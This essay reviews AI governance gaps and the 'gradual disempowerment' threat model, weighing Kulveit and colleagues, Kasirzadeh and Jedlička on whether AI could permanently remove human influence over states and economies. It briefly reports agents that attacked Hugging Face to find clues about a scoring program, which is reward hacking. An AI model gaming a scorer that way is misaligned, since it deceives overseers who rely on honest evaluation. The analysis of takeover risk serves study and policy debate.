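Legislators closed gaps in the rules quickly after disasters. But they tend to fix only what caused the disaster, and their determination fades. Two years after the 737 MAX reform, Congress exempted two more versions of the aircraft from the deadline for modern cockpit alerts.

A legal right to data was less useful than it sounds. The CFTC had its swap records but could not identify the London Whale trades in them, and X gave researchers almost no data for months after the EU granted them access. Independent measurements worked better. Scientists found radioactive fallout in children's teeth and traced a banned gas to eastern China without asking a government or company for its files. There are few such measurements for AI because most of the evidence is on the developers' own computers.

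The power to stop something helped only when someone was willing to use it. Cambridge's council used its power early, while the FAA waited for a second crash. A circuit breaker avoids this problem by setting the trigger in advance. Rosenbacke and colleagues recommend it because people can write the rule while they are calm instead of deciding in a panic. But the trigger can be wrong, as in the 2010 flash crash, when the exchanges were watching an index and should have been watching individual shares.

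Rules that governments could adjust did best over long periods, as the Montreal Protocol shows, but the power to adjust usually covers numerical limits and not the categories a rule applies to. Adjustment also depends on good measurements, since governments can't tell how to change a limit without seeing its effects.

### First steps and soft law

If binding law takes years, someone could start with a smaller step. Rosenbacke and colleagues base their case for doing so on fifty older mechanisms, but they do not fully support their claim that almost all of these began with one party's rule. Their list gives a source for each mechanism but does not systematically record who took the first step, and they call the examples illustrative. Some examples plainly do not fit the claim. American and Soviet inspectors could visit each other's missile sites only because both governments had signed a treaty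 in 1987, and the source given for car recalls is an act of Congress.

Recombinant DNA is a better example of a small first step leading to further rules, since eleven scientists asked for the halt and the rules grew from there. The American ban on most CFC spray cans is another. But Born's questions about derivatives show that such a step can also backfire. She acted alone, and Congress responded by taking away her agency's power to go further.

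Marchant's answer to slow legislation is soft law, meaning standards, codes and guidelines that no court can directly enforce. These are quicker to write than legislation, easier to abandon if they fail, and can apply across borders. He and a colleague collected 634 such programmes for AI and found that about two-thirds had no public mechanism for ensuring compliance. The more effective ones had legitimacy and some indirect means of enforcement. Stem cell researchers, for example, follow agreed standards because the leading journals will not publish their work otherwise.

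Soft law worked in the cases where those it covered needed something from the body that set the rules. Scientists followed the NIH guidelines because they needed grants. Before the United States had a central bank, the New York clearing house, an association of banks, examined its members when rumours spread and expelled those that failed the examination. The banks accepted this because they needed to be members. Long-Term Capital Management's lenders had no such arrangement.

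In a piece published by Carnegie Council, Marchant also expresses doubts about soft law for AI. Companies readily follow guidelines that make their products work with other companies' products, but not guidelines that cost them money. He thinks insurers could help by refusing to cover firms that ignore the standards, and courts could treat a well-established standard as evidence of what a careful company does. Soft law is therefore a good way to begin where someone already controls something developers need, but journals and research funders have little influence over a company that can pay for its own research. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest that investors, insurers, cloud providers and large customers could make independent supervision a condition of doing business, but they accept that this would bind only willing companies and that the rest would need a law.

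## Whether AI could make the gap permanent

People narrowed the gaps in the earlier cases by voting, suing, investigating and passing laws. These work only if someone with power has a reason to respond. The hypothesis of gradual disempowerment is that AI could slowly remove that reason. If the hypothesis is right, a governance gap could one day be impossible to close.

A gap can last a long time without being permanent. American presidents have had sole authority over nuclear weapons for about eighty years, but Congress could still try to change that. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) defines permanent disempowerment as people losing both meaningful influence over the direction of civilisation and any realistic way to get it back. Handing decisions to machines does not meet this definition if people can still replace the machines or change the arrangement.

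### The six claims

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, build the argument from six claims.

1. Economies, states and cultures give people much of what they want, but nothing guarantees that this will continue.
2. People keep these systems on course in two ways. They act deliberately, for example by voting and choosing what to buy, and they also have influence simply because the systems need their work and thought.
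3. If the systems need people less, both kinds of influence weaken, and the results may drift away from what people want.
4. Where a system already rewards something harmful, AI may pursue the reward more effectively than people do.
5. The systems affect one another, so a problem in one can make the others worse.
6. If several drift together, people could become unable to command resources or influence outcomes, and in the end perhaps unable to feed themselves.

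All of this could happen even if every AI system did what its owner asked and none became much more capable overnight. A firm that replaces its accountants, a ministry that automates its benefits office and a lonely person who prefers an AI companion may each be making a sensible choice. Kulveit and colleagues worry about the combined effect of millions of such choices.

### Explicit and implicit control

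Explicit control is the influence people use on purpose, through votes, purchases, strikes and boycotts. Implicit control is the influence they have because states and firms need them. Someone who buys a coffee exercises a little explicit control over what cafés sell. But she has money to spend mainly because an employer needs her work, and that need gives her implicit control.

Governments depend on people in the same way. They need workers to tax, officials to apply the law and soldiers who will follow orders. Even a dictator has to keep the police on his side. Scarry's argument about the Confederate deserters concerned implicit control, although she did not use the term. Kulveit and colleagues think people underestimate implicit control because nobody has seen a society without it.

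"Gradual Disempowerment" cites the historian Charles Tilly, who argued that states became more responsive because they relied on their citizens for money and military service. In an interview with Rob Wiblin, David Duvenaud, a co-author of the paper, discusses the possibility that democracy is only a "brief historical blip" that began around the Industrial Revolution, when ordinary people's work became more valuable. The timing is consistent with this explanation, but also with ones based on literacy, the growth of cities or the spread of new ideas.

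Votes may also depend on implicit control, since an election only matters if the losers leave office. Elections could continue but matter less if politicians ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to word them and what the existing law says. Dahl thought people could recover alienated authority only by revolution, and if AI ran most of the police and army, even a revolution might fail.

### A state that lives on AI profits

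Kulveit and colleagues use taxation to show how a state could stop needing its citizens. Suppose a government spends €100 billion a year. It raises €80 billion from workers, through taxes on their pay and spending, and €20 billion from company profits. (The figures are invented.)

1. Companies replace most of their workers with AI. Taxes from workers fall to €20 billion, but taxes on AI profits rise and bring the total from companies to €80 billion. The budget still balances.
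2. The government's interests change. Before, anything that cut workers' earnings by a tenth, such as an epidemic or a long strike, cost it about €8 billion. Now it costs €2 billion, while a 10% fall in profits costs €8 billion. Electricity for data centres becomes more urgent than schools.
3. The government uses the new revenue to pay everyone an income. People may live well, but they now depend on the state for money, and the state depends much less on them.
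4. A later government wants to ban protests or postpone an election. A general strike would once have stopped most of its revenue. Now the strikers have little work to withhold.

The last step is not inevitable, because a government that could ignore its citizens might still choose to serve them. Rentier states, which live on income such as oil revenue, are evidence that it might not. They need little tax from their citizens and can buy the loyalty of the elite and the army. *Position* (2026), a paper that calls for a tax on the use of AI, makes the same comparison, but its claim that most people in Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty is false for Saudi Arabia and Oman. Those two are better examples of countries where people live fairly comfortably but have little say in government.

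Norway is the obvious counterexample, since it earns a great deal from oil and is one of the world's most democratic countries. It was a democracy long before it found oil, so good institutions can apparently survive a large income that does not come from workers. But Norway still needs workers for almost everything else, so it is only a partial test.

The pressure in this example would also spread from the economy to politics and culture. AI companies could spend part of their profits on lobbying and campaign donations. Even without lobbying, ministers would hesitate to upset the firms that pay for most of the budget. The companies could also shape public opinion through advertising and the media they own. Kulveit and colleagues point out that most of the largest social media sites already belong to companies that invest heavily in advanced AI. Voters influenced this way might then support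 rules that increase the companies' profits further.

The paper's historical example is the tobacco industry, which spent decades using its money to influence laws and attitudes to smoking. But many countries now tax tobacco heavily and ban its advertising, because medical evidence changed public opinion and voters changed the law. The same connections between the economy, culture and politics can also help people correct a mistake.

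Kulveit and colleagues list governance gaps among the causes of this shift. They expect AI to spread faster than regulators can adapt, and its complexity to make supervision harder. Employers must pay minimum wages, follow safety rules and contribute to social security for human workers, but have few similar duties for AI. Suppose a worker earns €50,000 and the employer pays another €10,000 in social contributions. An AI system that does the job for €55,000 costs more than the worker's salary but still saves the employer €5,000. The gap in the rules therefore speeds up the change that regulators are struggling to follow. Kulveit and colleagues exaggerate when they write that AI operates in a "regulatory vacuum", since the EU AI Act was already in force, but that law does not address this difference in cost.

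### Kasirzadeh's accumulating harms

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024; published in a philosophy journal in 2025) describes a different slow route to disaster. Under her accumulative hypothesis, smaller harms from AI weaken society until it cannot survive a shock that it would once have withstood. Most accounts of existential risk from AI focus instead on a single decisive event, such as a takeover by a superintelligent system.

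Her illustration is set in 2040, when fake images and personalised propaganda have made rational public debate almost impossible. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, the richest 0.1% control more than 70% of the world's wealth, and governments watch their citizens constantly. Then a cyberattack that uses AI cuts off electricity on three continents. Markets crash, people distrust what the authorities say, and governments are too busy with their own crises to cooperate. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars, and civilisation may never recover.

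Kulveit and colleagues describe people losing control of an economy that might be booming, whereas in Kasirzadeh's account the economy collapses. Her account also deals more directly with what regulators can see. Each regulator may watch its own sector competently while nobody adds up the harms across sectors, much as each bank in 2008 knew its own contracts but not the whole chain. She therefore wants regulators of different sectors to share data and look for risks that build up between those sectors.

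She considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity's prospects. She replies that the modern world is much more connected, and cites COVID-19, which quickly disrupted economies and supply chains everywhere. The pandemic is good evidence that a shock can spread around the world. But most economies recovered within a few years, so it gives little reason to think the damage would be permanent.

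### The evidence so far

Several premises of the disempowerment argument are empirical: that states treat people better when they need them, that AI will become able to do most work more cheaply than people, and that people will hand over decisions as well as tasks. The sixth claim is a forecast and cannot be tested yet.

Labour's share of national income is the most obvious measure. Kulveit and colleagues put it at around 60% in the United States and say it has been remarkably stable for over a century. This slightly overstates its stability, because the official figure for American businesses has drifted downwards since about 2000. Most of that decline came before people used chatbots at work, and economists have other explanations for it, such as foreign competition and the growth of very large companies. A low share in 2025 or 2026 therefore does not show that AI is displacing workers.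 A sharp fall that began in the occupations and countries that use AI most would be stronger evidence.

The share could also give a late warning. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) models what happens to labour income as automation nears completion. Two forces pull against each other: fewer tasks need people, but AI can make people more productive at the tasks that remain. If the tasks that need people shrink from 50% of the total to 5%, human work in those tasks would have to become roughly ten times as valuable to keep total labour income the same. (These figures are invented too, and simplify the model.)

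Kulveit and colleagues present a similar simulation in which wages rise at first and then collapse before automation is complete. If that is right, good wages in 2026 would not rule out a later collapse. But the theory fits both rising and falling wages, so for now neither is much evidence for it.

Public agencies "increasingly rely on AI to generate, interpret, and execute policy", according to *The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026). The legal standards for delegating a decision, giving reasons for it and reviewing it in court still assume that a human official made it. The paper concludes that some AI systems should count as a fourth actor in society, alongside people, the state and businesses.

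People can rely on AI without losing much control, however. An official who asks AI to draft a letter can still write one herself. But an agency has lost much control if it has dismissed everyone who understood its rules, because it cannot easily go back to working without AI. A survey would count both as users of AI, so researchers also need to know how often officials overrule the software and whether the agency could manage without it.

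Some evidence supports the other premises, mostly on a small scale. The agents that attacked Hugging Face for clues about a scoring program fit the fourth claim, since they pursued a reward in a way nobody wanted. Anthropic's report that Claude leads a quarter of the company's research suggests that delegation can grow quickly within one company, although people still supervise the work. On culture, a 2026 study by Nozawa and colleagues found that children formed strong bonds within days with robots that could not speak. None of this shows that people can no longer reverse course.

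### Resistance and conflict

Petr Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, uses the study of children and robots to argue that people's reactions to AI will be hard to predict. In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), he thinks that Kasirzadeh treats society as passive, as do Kulveit and colleagues. In his view, their scenarios contain only reinforcing feedback, in which each change makes the next one more likely. Real societies also have feedback that slows or reverses a change. For example, job losses can lead to strikes, which can lead to laws that make job losses less common.

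Jedlička gives many historical examples of resistance to technological change. The Luddites, who were English textile workers, smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. Industrialisation later produced socialist movements that changed twentieth-century politics. Resistance to AI has already begun, with hunger strikes, attempts to sabotage models by corrupting their training data, and the American screenwriters' 2023 campaign for rules on AI. Jedlička adds that many of the workers now at risk are highly skilled and may be better at organising than the Luddites were.

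He also doubts that disempowerment would be the same everywhere. The European Union protects workers more than the United States does, and China's Communist Party can control both the technology and the public debate about it. He imagines conflict within countries too, between "AI-loyalists", whose jobs depend on the industry, and radicals who have lost their jobs to it. This conflict could begin before the most powerful systems exist. If enough people expect AI to transform society, their reaction could redirect or stop its development, which he calls a social singularity.

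Jedlička goes too far in saying that the scenarios leave out correction. Kasirzadeh allows for temporary recoveries and says that corrective feedback may contain a crisis until it crosses some threshold. Kulveit and colleagues discuss unions, protest and revolution, and argue that all of these would stop working. Jedlička acknowledges that they expect AI-assisted security forces to suppress a revolt, but he is right that they say little about how a conflict would develop before then.

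The historical examples also support both sides. The Luddites lost, and workers won better pay and the vote only later, when factories and armies needed millions of them. AI might end that need. But people would have reason to object before the last job disappeared, while they still had votes and work to withhold, so a lot depends on whether they become alarmed before they lose that power.

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes a scenario in which people become alarmed too late. Automation at first makes their lives better, so they do not revolt. Displaced workers receive generous payments, and some governments tax the rich and redistribute the money. By the time the pattern is obvious, turning off the automated systems would immediately collapse the economy. This story is not evidence, but it is a plausible answer to Jedlička, because most of his examples involve people whose lives had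 become worse.

Competition between countries makes resistance harder. A country that limits AI might fall behind one that does not, and Kulveit and colleagues fear that the most powerful economies could become those where people have the least influence. The differences between countries that Jedlička points to would then help only if the more cautious countries could stay cautious despite the competition. The Montreal Protocol dealt with a similar problem by restricting trade with countries that did not join, but CFCs were a tiny part of the economy compared with what AI might become.

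Jedlička also concedes that past societies' success at correcting themselves may be survivorship bias, that a failed revolt can strengthen the existing order, and that events could follow the gradual scenarios for a long time before any upheaval. His paper gives good reasons to doubt that people would lose their influence smoothly, but less reason to think that they would win it back.

### Taxes, shares and votes

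Another objection is that elected governments can tax AI profits and share out the money, as they already do with other income. *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous* (2025) reports an argument that earlier industrial economies did well when they combined new machines with collective bargaining and social insurance. Collective bargaining works only if employers need workers, but social insurance could continue as long as voters can make the government pay for it.

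Kulveit and colleagues reply that redistribution solves the economic problem by making people rely entirely on the state, at a time when the state has less reason to care about them. They probably underestimate how much influence people can keep through elections without working. Most pensioners in rich democracies do not work, and many depend on the government for their income, yet politicians compete for their support because so many of them vote. But pensioners live among workers who expect to retire one day, in states that need those workers. Nobody knows what would happen if almost all voters were in the same position as pensioners.

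People could own shares in AI companies instead of relying on the state. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that ownership would protect people's influence. They cite an argument that the English landed aristocracy lost power to entrepreneurs despite owning most of the country's wealth at the start of the Industrial Revolution. Duvenaud makes a similar point about kings, who once owned everything and ended up as figureheads. Few members of either group went hungry, so these examples support the fear of losing control more than the fear of being unable to meet basic needs.

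*Position* suggests that governments address the problem of timing by passing a tax on AI use early, before they lose the incentive to look after their citizens. That makes sense if the danger is that later governments will not want to act. But a successful tax would make the state dependent on AI revenue, which is the situation the paper warns about. The rules on who receives the money, and how hard it is for a government to cut recipients off, would matter at least as much as the tax.

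### AI as a tool for regulators

AI might also help public bodies keep up. In a December 2025 interview with the podcast host Qureshi, Rose Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought warns that AI could concentrate power in a small group, possibly without anyone deliberately seizing it. The remedies that interest her include AI tools that help people make sense of the world, and giving several branches of government access to the best systems. If only the executive had them, a parliament or court might be unable to follow what it was doing. Kulveit and colleagues also suggest AI delegates that would represent people's interests in negotiations too fast or complex for them to follow.

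AI could probably have sorted out the inconsistent swap records that hid the London Whale from the CFTC. A program that read every Boeing document might have connected the slow response in the simulator with the decision to make MCAS more powerful. In both cases, AI could have shortened the observational lag, provided the regulator had a right to see the records.

It would have done much less about deliberate choices. Congress could see without better software that it was ending the CFTC's authority over most swaps. The same problem would limit well-designed AI advisers that told people when they were losing control. Born's warnings did not change Congress's mind, and even a more intelligent adviser would need people to be willing to listen.

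Regulators would probably also have to buy their tools from the companies they supervise, which would be a new way of delegating to the maker. Kulveit and colleagues point out that if people cannot follow an AI system's decisions, they may need another AI system to review them. METR already relied on AI this way to investigate the Hugging Face attack. A regulator could reduce the risk by using tools from several suppliers and testing whether each tool finds known faults hidden in the records.

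### What would count for or against permanence

Kulveit and colleagues propose several measures of human influence, including AI's share of the economy (counted separately from labour and capital), the proportion of major company decisions that AI makes, and the complexity of new laws. These measures could show that people are losing influence, but not whether they could recover it. The best evidence on whether a loss is permanent would come from attempts to reverse it.

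| What to watch | Evidence for permanence | Evidence against |
|---|---|---|
| Work | Labour's share falls sharply, and strikes stop winning concessions | AI spreads widely while workers keep their share or regain it |
| Taxes | A state that lives on AI profits cuts rights or payments, and voters cannot restore them | Such a state keeps its elections fair and changes policy when it loses them |
| Public services | An agency tries to stop using an AI system and cannot | Agencies change suppliers or return work to people |
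| Law | Parliaments repeatedly pass limits on AI that nobody can enforce | A strict rule survives for years against the industry's wishes |
| Other countries | Countries that limit AI give up because they fall too far behind | Countries keep different rules and remain prosperous |

A failed attempt would be weaker evidence than a successful one, because reforms fail for many ordinary reasons, including the fishery problem. Prosperity would not settle the question either, because Kulveit and colleagues expect that people could grow richer while losing influence.

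The most worrying result would be that a government decides, with public support, to take an important task back from AI and finds that nobody is left who can do it. An agency could test for this before an emergency by running one important service without AI for a week each year and publishing a list of what went wrong.
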